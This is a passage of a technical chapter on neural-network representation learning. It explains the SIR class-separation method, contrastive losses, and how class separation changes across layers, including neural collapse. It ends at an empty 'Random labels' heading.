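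In one version of the method, training starts with a weight of 1 from each input unit to the hidden unit with the same number, and 0 everywhere else. If the inputs are images with pixels of −1 or 1, each hidden unit initially responds to only one pixel, with an activity of −0.46 or 0.46. Suppose the first update is for the letters c and e. If a unit's pixel is the same in both letters, yᵢ = yᵢ′ and its weights don't change. If the pixel differs, yᵢ − yᵢ′ is ±0.92 and both slope factors are 0.79, so the update changes the unit's weights from all the differing pixels by about 0.73η. The update therefore strengthens the units that already distinguish the two letters. The other units can begin to distinguish them only after updates for other pairs of letters have changed their weights.

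When a class has several members, such as noisy versions of one letter, the method also needs an attraction energy for pairs of inputs from the same class. This energy is the same expression with the opposite sign, so lowering it pulls the representations of each pair together.

### The closest pair

At each step, the method computes the distance between every pair of representations and pushes only the closest pair apart, rather than simply following the slope of the total energy. It stops when the smallest distance exceeds a chosen value or no longer increases.

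A cube shows why this rule is necessary. The chapter's example places three patterns on the corners of a cube so that each pair is at Hamming distance 2. A fourth pattern also fits, because each pair of the corners (−1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) differs in exactly two positions. These four corners form a regular tetrahedron. Ordinary classifiers also approach equal distances between classes late in training, which is called neural collapse and is described in the next section.

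This arrangement has the same total energy as a very poor one in which two of the four patterns share the corner (−1, −1, −1) and the other two share (1, 1, 1).

| | Alternate corners | Two opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distances of the six pairs | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Sum of the distances | 12 | 12 |
| Repulsion energy | −48 | −48 |
| Smallest distance | 2 | 0 |

Both arrangements have the lowest possible energy, because each of the three units can separate at most four of the six pairs. But in the second arrangement, two pairs of patterns each share a code, which is the ambiguity the method should prevent. Training that lowered only the total energy could end in either arrangement. The closest-pair rule favours the alternate corners because it increases the smallest distance.

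The rule is better at preventing a collapse than at repairing one. The update contains the factor yᵢ − yᵢ′, so it pushes two representations apart most weakly when they are close together, and not at all if they coincide. The slope factors also approach zero when a unit's activity is near −1 or 1. For example, if a unit's activities for two patterns are 0.99 and 0.98, the difference is 0.01 and the slope factors are 0.02 and 0.04, so the unit hardly changes.

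For classes with several members, the chapter describes picking two inputs at random, then pushing them apart if their classes differ and pulling them together if they don't. Random choice shares a weakness with the total energy, since it gives the closest pair no priority. Liou and Cheng, in *Forced Accretion and Assimilation Based on Self-Organizing Neural Network* (2011), restated the algorithm with a stricter rule. Each step pulls together the two members of the same class that are furthest apart and pushes apart the closest two inputs from different classes. Their learning rate for repulsion is 0.1, ten times the rate for attraction.

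Both versions require computing the distances between all pairs at every step. Fifty-two letters make 1,326 pairs, but a million images would make about 500 billion.

### Training several layers

The chapter gives two ways to train a network with several layers. The first, which works from the bottom up, trains the first hidden layer alone, records its representation of every input, and uses these representations as the inputs for training the second hidden layer. It then repeats the process for each layer up to the output. Each layer starts from representations that the layer below has already separated, and later training never changes the earlier weights.

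The second way applies the energy only to the output layer and trains the layers below by back-propagation. The network processes both inputs of a pair and computes an error signal for every unit under each input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal times the incoming activity for the first input, minus the same product for the second. Because the energy isn't applied to the lower layers, their codes don't have to be far apart as long as the output codes are.

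Some tasks, such as exclusive-or, require more than one layer. A single layer of threshold units cannot give both members of each class the same code and the two classes different codes, because at least one unit would have to be on for one class and off for the other. That unit would compute exclusive-or, which no single threshold unit can do. Bottom-up training therefore has to solve such a task in stages, with a first layer that gives the two classes different codes without giving all members of each class the same code.

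Liou, Chen and Huang write that bottom-up training is free from both ambiguous codes and premature saturation, the long plateau in the error discussed in the previous section. It avoids ambiguous codes only if the layer has room for distinct codes and training succeeds. The algorithm does not guarantee that it avoids premature saturation, because the update contains the same kind of slope factor that makes a saturated output unit learn slowly in ordinary back-propagation.

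Another way to separate classes in every hidden layer is to train for linear separability directly. *Hidden Classification Layers* (2023) attaches an extra linear output layer to each hidden layer and trains it to classify the input from that layer's representation. The classes then need to lie on the right sides of a few linear boundaries, but the distances between them do not otherwise matter.

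### Fifty-two letters

The main experiment used the letters A to Z and a to z, each stored as an image of 16 × 16 black or white pixels and treated as its own class. Liou, Chen and Huang trained a network with one layer of 256 units, then measured the Hamming distance from each letter to its nearest neighbour, both between the images and between the trained codes. Every distance was below 90 for the images and above 100 for the codes. They also trained networks with three layers of 256 units, and tried both orthogonal and small random starting weights. The nearest-neighbour distances between codes exceeded 100 in every case.

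To judge these numbers, the chapter estimates an ideal distance. A layer with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so each of the 52 letters could have an equal share of 2²⁵⁶/52. If each share consisted of all the codes within some radius of the letter's own code, the radius would be about 111. Neighbouring letters would then be about 222 apart, much farther than the trained codes were.

But even three codes cannot all be 222 bits apart, so 52 cannot. Each bit has only two values, so it can differ in at most two of the three pairs. The average distance between three 256-bit codes is therefore at most 256 × 2/3, or about 171. The chapter's estimate is wrong because neighbourhoods of this shape cannot fill the hypercube without overlapping.

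The same count gives the correct limit for 52 letters. If a bit is 1 for k letters and 0 for the rest, it separates k(52 − k) pairs, which is largest when k is 26. It then separates 26 × 26 = 676 of the 1,326 pairs. With 256 bits, the average distance is at most

256 × 676 / 1,326 ≈ 130.5.

The smallest distance cannot exceed the average, so it is at most 130. Coding theorists call this the Plotkin bound, and some codes almost reach it. *Supervised Online Hashing via Hadamard Codebook Learning* (2019) uses Hadamard matrices, square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows have a dot product of zero. Two such rows differ in exactly half their positions, so any 52 rows of a 256 × 256 Hadamard matrix are exactly 128 apart from one another.

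The smallest distance between the trained codes was more than three-quarters of the best possible value, so the codes were much nearer the optimum than Liou, Chen and Huang thought. They also reported as a good sign that the largest distances for several letters approached 222. But the average distance cannot exceed 130.5, so such large distances between some pairs leave less separation for others.

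However, random codes are also near the optimum, so being near it is less impressive than it sounds. If we choose each of the 256 bits by coin toss, two codes differ in 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If we draw 52 codes this way, every pair will differ in more than 100 positions about two times out of three.

A layer with random weights can encode a new image, unlike a lookup table of random codes. If two images differ in h of 256 pixels, the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = 1 − 2h/256, and a threshold unit with random weights and no bias separates them with probability θ/180°. For images that differ in 60 pixels, θ is about 58°, so their codes would differ in about 82 positions. For images that differ in 90 pixels, the codes would differ in about 103 positions. Some of the increase in distance would therefore occur without any training. Liou, Chen and Huang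 compared the trained codes only with the raw images, so their experiment does not measure how much the SIR method adds to the separation a random layer would produce.

### Recalling noisy letters

Large distances between codes make them tolerant of errors. If every two codes differ in at least d bits, a code with up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, is still closest to its original. For example, codes that differ in at least 101 bits tolerate any 50 wrong bits. *Error Correction Maximization for Deep Image Hashing* (2018) uses this rule from coding theory to choose codes for classes of images.

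Liou, Chen and Huang tested their network's tolerance by turning it into an associative memory, a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. They trained a hidden layer on the 52 letters with the SIR method, fixed its weights, and then trained an output layer to reproduce each letter's image from its hidden code. During recall, the network repeatedly fed its output back to its input, so each pass could remove more of the damage. When they reversed 30% of the pixels at random, most of the damaged letters settled into a stable pattern within five passes.

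The chapter illustrates the recall with examples but gives no success rate and no comparison with another method. A simple calculation suggests that the task was easier than the damaged images make it look. Reversing 30% of an image's 256 pixels changes about 77 of them. If another letter differs from the original in 60 pixels, the damaged image will, on average, agree with that letter in 18 of those 60 and disagree with it in 59 of the other 196. The damaged image therefore differs from the wrong letter in about 42 + 59 = 101 pixels, compared with 77 for the right one. Comparing the damaged image with each stored letter, pixel by pixel, would nearly always find the right letter without any hidden layer.

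The hidden layer could even have made the task harder, because a layer that spreads out similar letters can also spread out a letter and its damaged copy. By the formula above, a random layer would turn 77 reversed pixels into about 95 reversed bits in the code. The attraction energy is meant to address this problem, but it can act only on variations that occur in the training set. The letters experiment used only one clean image per class, so there was no attraction between damaged copies and their originals.

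### Tests against back-propagation and support vector machines

Liou and Cheng later tested the method on standard data sets, using three in *Implementation of the MLP Kernel* (2008) and adding four more in their 2011 chapter. In both, they trained the lower layers with the SIR method and placed ordinary trained layers on top to produce the class labels. They compared the resulting network with one trained entirely by back-propagation and with a support vector machine.

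A support vector machine uses a function called a kernel to compare inputs as if it had mapped them into a space with many more dimensions, then finds the boundary there that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Both it and the SIR method depend on the hardest cases, which are the points nearest the boundary for the support vector machine and the closest pairs from different classes for the SIR method. But the user chooses a support vector machine's kernel in advance, whereas the SIR method trains the mapping, so Liou, Chen and Huang describe their network as an adjustable kernel. They add that a support vector machine separates only two classes, so a task with many classes requires several machines, while one SIR layer separates all the classes at once.

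The table gives the percentage of correct answers on examples that the systems had not seen in training.

| Data set | SIR method | Back-propagation | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 97.3 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Breast cancer | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Parkinson's disease | 91.3 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| Sonar | 86.6 | 84.1 | 88.0 |
| Wine | 98.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Ionosphere | 90.6 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
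| Gene promoters | 86.6 | 85.7 | 89.4 |

The SIR method outperformed back-propagation on all seven data sets, but the support vector machine outperformed the SIR method on five and matched it on wine. The SIR method's advantage on the iris data was two flowers out of 150. The comparison with back-propagation is also uneven because the networks differed in size. For the gene promoters, Liou and Cheng used 100 units in each SIR layer but only 20 and 5 in the two hidden layers of the back-propagation network.

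The SIR networks classified every training example correctly on all seven data sets, but they misclassified about 13% of new sonar and promoter examples. As with the constructive algorithms in the previous section, perfect separation of the training classes evidently does not guarantee success on new inputs.

Liou and Cheng emphasise that the SIR layers do not use class labels, although the algorithm does use them to determine whether two inputs belong to the same class. It does not need to identify which class that is. In their view, the front layers sort inputs into categories and the last layers label those categories.

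Their stopping rule contains a milder form of the mistake about the ideal distance. They add layers until the squared distance between the closest inputs of different classes is about 4n, where n is the number of units in the layer. Reaching 4n requires every unit to have opposite activities for any two classes, which is possible for two classes but not for three, the other case to which they apply the rule. With three classes, the average squared distance is at most 8n/3, so for a layer of five units it is at most 13.3, well below the rule's target of about 20.

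### Contrastive losses

The idea of pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart is now common in machine learning. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*, trained a network to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Learning from pairs suits this task because the system has to compare people who were not in the training set. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2005), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, then introduced a contrastive loss that has become the standard example. If D is the distance between the representations of two inputs, the loss is

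½D² for a similar pair, and
½ max(0, m − D)² for a dissimilar pair,

where m is a fixed distance called the margin. The first expression is the attraction energy of the SIR method for one pair. The second differs from the repulsion energy in an important way. Suppose m is 1, and consider two dissimilar pairs, one 0.1 apart and the other 0.9 apart. The contrastive loss pushes the first pair with a force of 0.9 and the second with a force of 0.1, and it ignores pairs more than 1 apart. The repulsion energy, −½D², does the reverse, with forces of 0.1 and 0.9. The contrastive loss therefore concentrates on close pairs automatically, whereas the SIR method has to search for them. The margin also keeps the representations from flying apart, which in the SIR method is the job of the hypercube's walls.

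Hadsell and colleagues note that attraction alone would usually make the network give every input the same representation, since all the distances would then be zero. They compare the loss to a system of springs in which some always pull, while others push until their ends are m apart and then exert no force.

Their experiments with handwritten 4s and 9s show how the choice of training pairs determines which differences a representation discards. They made copies of each image shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels in either direction. When they counted only images with closely matching pixels as similar, the network's two-dimensional output split into five clusters, one for each position. When they also counted an image and its shifted copies as similar, the clusters disappeared and copies of the same digit landed close together. The added pairs had made the network largely invariant to position.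 In the SIR method, the class labels determine which images count as similar, so the layer learns to discard whatever varies within a class.

Khosla and colleagues adapted a related loss to class labels in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Each training step takes a batch of examples and treats each one in turn as the anchor a. With P the set of other examples of the anchor's class, and s(a, j) the similarity between the anchor and example j, the anchor's loss, as *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives it, is

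−(1/|P|) Σ log [exp s(a, p) / Σ exp s(a, j)],

where the first sum runs over the members p of P and the second over every other example j in the batch. This equals

log Σ exp s(a, j) − the average of s(a, p).

The second term's contribution falls as the anchor's average similarity to its own class rises. The first term is a smooth version of a maximum. If the similarities are 9, 5 and 1, the term is 9.02, so nearly all of the push falls on the most similar example. *Deep Learning for Forensic Identification of Source* (2025) rewrites the loss in a similar way to explain it, but includes only examples of other classes in the first term. In that form, the loss closely resembles the rule of pushing apart the closest pair from different classes, but it doesn't require a search through the whole training set.

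In the original form, the first term also includes the anchor's own class. *SINCERE* (2023) points out that the loss can therefore push some examples of the same class apart, contrary to its purpose. The SIR method never does this directly, because it repels only pairs from different classes.

These similarities do not mean that contrastive losses descend from the SIR method, since researchers had tried the basic idea several times before 2000. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) traces explicit training for distances to work by Bromley and colleagues in 1993 and to the two papers by Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun. Liou, Chen and Huang credit similar energies to several groups from 1990 onwards, and mention a 1993 method by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Daniel Prelinger with a similar objective.

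### Codes chosen in advance

If the goal is only to give classes distant codes, we can choose the codes first and train a network to produce them. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* applies this approach to a classifier's outputs. It requires the codes of any two classes to differ in many positions, and any two positions to divide the classes differently. If two output units made the same division, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second unit would not help correct them. The SIR method has the first requirement but not the second.

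A similar problem arises in image search, where systems store a short binary code for each image and find related images by Hamming distance. *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (2019) assigns each class a central code and trains the network to give the class's images codes near it. Central codes learned from the images, with varying distances between them, did no better than central codes with distances fixed in advance. This weakens the case for letting codes move freely during training, which is one of the SIR method's attractions, although the result comes from image search and a different learning procedure.

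Equal distances also discard information about which classes resemble each other. The repulsion energy treats the pair c and e exactly like the pair c and W. *Deep Hashing with Semantic Hash Centers for Image Retrieval* (2025) tries to preserve both similarity and separation by training the central codes with one term that reflects how similar the classes are and another that keeps all the codes at least a minimum distance apart. Liou, Chen and Huang considered an alternative that would preserve the arrangement of the inputs, but rejected it because their goal was separation.

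### What the units come to encode

The SIR method makes it easy to check whether a layer separates the classes. A table of distances between classes shows which ones the next layer is likely to confuse, and training works on exactly those pairs. The method reveals much less about what any single unit encodes.

Suppose we train ten units on two letters, A and B. The distance is greatest when all ten units have opposite activities for the two letters, so the best possible layer contains ten versions of the same distinction, some with reversed signs. Nothing in the update makes the units differ, because each unit's change depends only on its own activity and the inputs. The energy is no lower when one unit detects the pointed top of the A and another the curves of the B than when all ten are copies of a single detector. Liou and Cheng's stopping rule for two classes also requires this redundancy,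 because it is met only when every unit in the last SIR layer separates the two classes.

With more classes, the units have to make different distinctions, but these need not correspond to anything people would name. To separate as many pairs of letters as possible, a unit should be on for 26 of the 52 letters and off for the others. There are about 248 trillion ways to divide the letters like this. One separates the capitals from the small letters, but most are arbitrary mixtures, and the repulsion energy is the same for all of them. With only 52 images in 256 dimensions, a unit can also learn almost any of these divisions, as Bullinaria found when he separated random groups of words.

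Distances also stay the same if we renumber the units or reverse the sign of one of them. For example, reversing the first unit turns one of the chapter's two ideal arrangements of three patterns on the cube into the other. So even a perfect result doesn't determine what a unit's "on" state means, and two training runs with equally good separation may share no units.

Separable codes can be built from units that can be described. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) builds a decision tree while placing the boundaries of its first-layer units one at a time. Each path through the tree is a list of boundaries and the side of each on which an input lies. The second layer has one unit for every path that ends in a positive example, so each positive training example turns on exactly one unit and each negative example turns on none.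 The codes for a positive and a negative example therefore differ in a single position, the smallest possible difference between distinct codes, but the classes are still linearly separable. Each second-layer unit stands for a region of the input space that can be described by a list of conditions.

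## How class separation changes from layer to layer

The SIR method compares pairs of inputs and pushes different classes apart in a chosen layer, whereas ordinary training only reduces the error at the output. The output layer of a classifier computes one weighted sum per class and picks the largest, so it can classify every training input correctly only if flat boundaries separate the classes in the last hidden layer. Earlier layers don't have to separate them, so the separation could increase evenly from layer to layer or almost entirely in a few layers.

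### Three measures of separation

The first measure of class separation is a layer's linear probe error, the proportion of inputs that a linear probe trained on that layer assigns to the wrong class. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate probe on each layer.

The second measure compares the scatter within classes with the scatter between them. Suppose there are n inputs, with nₖ of them in class k. Let mₖ be the average representation of class k, and m the average of all the representations. Then

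within-class scatter = (1/n) Σ |h − mₖ|², added up over all inputs, with k the class of each input, and
between-class scatter = (1/n) Σ nₖ |mₖ − m|², added up over all classes.

The ratio of the first to the second is small when each class is compact and the class means are far apart.

The third is the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *How deep is deep enough?* They first rescale every unit's activity to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of ½ over all inputs. For a layer with D units,

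GDV = (1/√D) × (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes).

Shuffled labels give a value of about 0, and better separation gives a more negative value.

A hypothetical example uses one unit from each of five layers and four inputs, two from class A and two from class B. The mean activations for the two classes stay at 2 and 8, but each layer halves the distance between every activation and its class mean.

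| Layer | Class A | Class B | Errors of the best threshold | Within-class / between-class scatter | GDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, 6 | 4, 12 | 1 of 4 | 1.78 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 6, 10 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 1.5, 2.5 | 7.5, 8.5 | 0 | 0.028 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 1.75, 2.25 | 7.75, 8.25 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.91 |

In layer 3, every point is 1 away from its class mean, and both class means are 3 away from the overall mean of 5, so the scatter ratio is 1²/3² = 0.11. The mean distance is 2 within classes and 6 between them. The standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16. Rescaling it to ½ divides all distances by 6.32, so the GDV is (2 − 6)/6.32 = −0.63.

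The three measures change differently across the same layers. The best threshold makes no errors from layer 2 onwards, so the later layers would seem to do nothing if measured with a probe. The GDV improves quickly and then levels off, while the scatter ratio falls by a factor of four with each layer. Studies that use different measures can therefore seem to disagree about whether separation is gradual.

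The GDV can reach −1 only when there are two classes, although Schilling and colleagues describe −1 as perfect separation and consider the measure comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. The rescaling fixes the average squared distance over all pairs of inputs at D/2. With K classes of equal size, a fraction (K − 1)/K of the pairs are from different classes, so their average squared distance is at most (D/2) × K/(K − 1). The GDV therefore cannot fall below −√(K/(2(K − 1))), which is about −0.75 for ten classes.

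### Separation in trained networks

Alain and Bengio applied their probes to Inception v3 and ResNet-50, two deep image classifiers, and found that linear separability rose steadily with depth. This rise depends on the units' nonlinear functions. If a layer computed only weighted sums, any flat boundary that separated the classes after the layer would correspond to one that already did so before it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*.

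Zhang and colleagues measure partial separability by pairing every input of one class with every input of the other and finding the direction in activation space that puts the largest proportion of pairs in the same order. In layer 1 of the example, the B point lies above the A point in three of the four pairs, so partial separability is 0.75. In all later layers it is 1. Finding the best direction is too slow for real networks, so in their experiments they used the direction between the class means and gave more weight to pairs further apart. They tested eight types of network, including AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer, on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. Layers nearer the output separated the two classes better, and separability in the hidden layers rose and fell with training accuracy.

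Schilling and colleagues found a less even pattern in networks with 15 fully connected layers. The GDV on test images went through up to three phases: it stayed level or got worse, then improved rapidly, then levelled off or improved slowly.

| Images | Layers before rapid improvement | Layers of rapid improvement | GDV at the end of rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 5 | about −0.4 |
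| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | 5 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5 | 5 | about −0.1 |

They suggest that harder images need preparatory transformations that recombine the classes. If so, the early layers may do necessary work that does not show up in any measure of separation. They also trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10, and found that all four followed the same curve from the input upwards. The shallow networks stopped earlier on the curve rather than compressing all of it into fewer layers.

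*Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (Ho, 2022) measures class separation by the proportion of images whose nearest neighbour in a layer belongs to a different class. Ho examined LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits, and residual networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Many layers reduced this proportion, but most of the reduction came in the last few. In the residual networks, many of the layers that only rescale activity temporarily increased it.

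Networks can sometimes learn to separate classes without labels. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network on handwritten digits without labels, and its GDV improved for about 30 layers before getting worse. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a network without labels on images of airplanes and automobiles, the classes were less separable in the hidden layers than in the raw images. Later training with labels quickly reversed this. A likely reason for the difference is that images of the same digit already resemble each other, so a network that groups similar images also groups digits. Photographs of airplanes may resemble photographs of automobiles as much as they resemble other photographs of airplanes.

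### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, proposed that each layer improves separation by roughly the same factor. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is a version of the scatter ratio:

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

Here S_w and S_b are matrices that record the within-class and between-class scatter in every direction, S_b⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S_b, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The measure counts within-class scatter only along directions in which the class means differ. With a single unit, it equals the ratio in the example above. If Dₗ is the fuzziness after l layers and D₀ that of the raw input, the law is

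Dₗ ≈ ρˡ D₀,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. On a graph of log D against depth, the points then lie on a straight line.

He and Su trained networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, using three training methods. The correlation between depth and the logarithm of the fuzziness D was between −0.997 and −1.000 in all nine cases. In one 20-layer network, each layer multiplied D by a factor ρ of about 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2% of its initial value.

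The law holds only under certain conditions:

- Training has to continue for long enough. In the 20-layer network, the pattern emerged after about 100 of the 600 passes through the data. Before training, fuzziness can even increase with depth, and early in training the lower layers improve faster.
- The network needs batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread within each batch of examples. Without it, the pattern did not appear.
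- In residual networks, the factor is constant per block of two or three layers, not per layer. The fit was worse in an 18-layer residual network.
- The pattern did not appear in BERT. He and Su suggest that this may be because language models learn features of tokens and not of whole sentences.

For each training method, they also chose the learning rate that gave the best fit to the law, from seven options for two methods and five for the third. The near-perfect correlations therefore show that networks can separate classes this evenly, but not that they usually do.

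He and Su argue that a network is more robust when its layers contribute equally to separating the classes. For example, two layers can reduce fuzziness to a quarter if each halves it, or if one quarters it and the other leaves it unchanged. A disturbance that adds 0.01 to both layers' factors raises the result to 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601 in the first case and 0.26 × 1.01 = 0.2626 in the second. The argument assumes that a disturbance affects every layer's factor equally, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

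*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a similar law for deep linear networks, whose units compute only weighted sums. Separation improves by at least a constant factor per layer if the network fits its training targets exactly, its weights satisfy a balance condition and its layers are more than twice as wide as the number of classes. The proof uses the plain scatter ratio, which a linear layer can change even though it cannot improve linear separability. Suppose one unit separates two classes, with a between-class scatter of 1 and a within-class scatter of 0.25, and a second unit has only within-class scatter, of 4. The ratio is 4.25. If the next layer makes the second unit's activity ten times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.29, but the classes overlap as much as before and the fuzziness stays at 0.25. The proof therefore does not explain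 He and Su's results, and they regard nonlinearity as crucial to their law.

### Uneven separation

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, point out that just as many networks break the law as follow it. They trained networks on handwritten digits and varied how nonlinear the units were by changing the slope of the units' response to negative sums. They also varied the amount of randomness in training in four ways, including by changing the learning rate and the number of examples per update. In strongly nonlinear networks with little randomness, the deeper layers did most of the separating. In nearly linear networks with much randomness, the shallower layers did. In networks between these extremes, the layers contributed equally, and these networks were the most accurate on test images.

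Shi and colleagues compare a network to a chain of springs joined by blocks that slide on a rough surface. One end of the chain is fixed and the other is pulled. Each spring's extension stands for the separation that one layer contributes. The springs would stretch equally without friction, but friction makes each block absorb part of the pull, so the springs near the fixed end stretch less. For example, if four springs stretch by 4 in total and friction makes each one stretch 0.2 more than the one before, the extensions are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Shaking the chain reduces the effect of friction, just as randomness in training reduces the imbalance between layers.

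This analogy is not derived from the equations of a network, but it led to a useful prediction. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the deeper layers contributed too much of the class separation. When Shi and colleagues added randomness, as the analogy suggested, the layers' contributions became more equal and test accuracy improved.

### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer can reach a more specific arrangement than linear separability requires. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes this arrangement. The terminal phase begins when the network first classifies all its training examples correctly. Training can continue because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, never quite reaches zero and still falls as correct answers become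 more confident. Papyan and colleagues found that four properties developed during this phase in three types of network and seven datasets.

1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so all the training inputs of a class approach a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from their common centre.
3. The output layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
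4. The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the input's representation.

The second property determines the angles between the class means. Suppose there are K means, measured from their centre and rescaled to length 1, and the cosine of the angle between any two is c. They add up to zero because the centre is their average. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero, but it also equals the sum of all their dot products with one another:

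0 = K + K(K − 1)c, so c = −1/(K − 1).

For two classes, c is −1, so the means lie on opposite sides of the centre. For four classes, it is −1/3, and the means are arranged like alternate corners of a cube, which was the ideal arrangement in the SIR method. For a thousand classes, it is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles. For K points at the same distance from a centre, this arrangement makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. Ordinary training thus approaches the goal of the SIR method without comparing two inputs.

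The fourth property follows from the second and third. If h is an input's representation and mₖ is the mean of class k, both measured from the centre, the squared distance between them is |h|² − 2h·mₖ + |mₖ|². The first term doesn't depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because the means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·mₖ. If the output weights are proportional to the means and the biases are equal, the class with that mean also has the highest score.

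The arrangement is less regular when some classes have far fewer examples than others, because the means of the rare classes can move closer together. Neural collapse also takes longer to develop than the even increase in separation from layer to layer. In He and Su's 20-layer network, the straight line was clear after 100 passes through the data, but the fuzziness of the last hidden layer did not settle until after 400.

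### Late layers that add little

Later layers can continue to compress the representations after a middle layer has made the classes linearly separable. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues found that sufficiently deep image classifiers divide into two parts. The first makes the classes linearly separable, and the second, which they call the tunnel, compresses the representations but hardly improves accuracy. The tunnel appears early in training and is longer when the network has more capacity than the task requires.

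Representations from the tunnel were also less useful for images unlike the training data, probably because of compression. If a network learns to tell animals from vehicles and each class shrinks to a point, cats and dogs have the same representation in the last hidden layer, although they may still differ in an earlier one.

A tunnel can occur even when every layer reduces the scatter ratio by the same factor. In the five-layer example, each layer divides the ratio by four, but layers 3 to 5 correct no errors. Those layers are useful for making the classes more compact, but not for classifying the training inputs.

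Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used topology, which studies properties such as the number of separate pieces and loops in a shape, to look for redundant layers. The method connects points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, counts the resulting clusters and loops, and follows them from layer to layer. Paluzo-Hidalgo applied it to a network that used 21 measurements of fetal heart rate and contractions to distinguish normal from concerning cases. The network had hidden layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 units. All the topological changes occurred within the first three layers, so Paluzo-Hidalgo trained a new network with a single hidden layer of 32 units, which had an accuracy of 0.96. The paper does not give the larger network's accuracy, so it is unclear whether removing the layers reduced accuracy.

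Topology is also an indirect guide to separation. Linearly separable classes always form separate clusters at a small enough connecting distance, but separate clusters need not be linearly separable. The paper's example is two concentric circles, which are separate from the start. No straight line divides them, so the network has to move the points into three dimensions before it can separate them linearly.

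### Training every layer to separate the classes

*Hidden Classification Layers*, mentioned in the previous section, tests whether networks do better when their early layers must also separate the classes. Training minimises the error at the output plus a weighted sum of the errors of extra classifiers attached to the hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

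| Network and images | Ordinary training | With extra classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 63.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 with shifted and mirrored copies | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with shifted and mirrored copies | 74.7 | 75.4 |

Accuracy improved in every case, but the gains for ResNet-18 were much smaller when the training data included shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The extra classifiers and the copies may partly solve the same problem, overfitting to the training images. The researchers also searched for the best weights for the extra errors, which gave the new networks more chances to do well.

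The extra classifiers improved the GDV of almost all layers. But with or without them, the GDV improved only slightly or fluctuated in the early layers, then improved sharply in the last ones.

### Training data and new data

Separation is usually better on the training data than on new data. Schilling and colleagues found a better GDV for training images than for new ones in every layer of their CIFAR-10 networks. Ho found that this difference was largest in the final layers, and that late in training, separation in the hidden layers improved mostly for the training images. When Ho trained LeNet-5 on 60,000 digits, it misclassified 0.3% of the training images and 1.2% of the test images. With 10,000 digits, the training error was again 0.3%, but the test error was 2.6%. The two networks therefore separated the training classes almost equally well at the output, although one did much better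 on new digits.

In the abstract of a talk for the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar*, Donoho credits neural collapse with better performance on new data. But in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about a follow-up paper, the researchers report that collapse occurs on test data "at a much slower rate". Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (2023) that too much separation can cause overfitting, because features that work on new data require the classes to stay somewhat entangled.

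### Random labels

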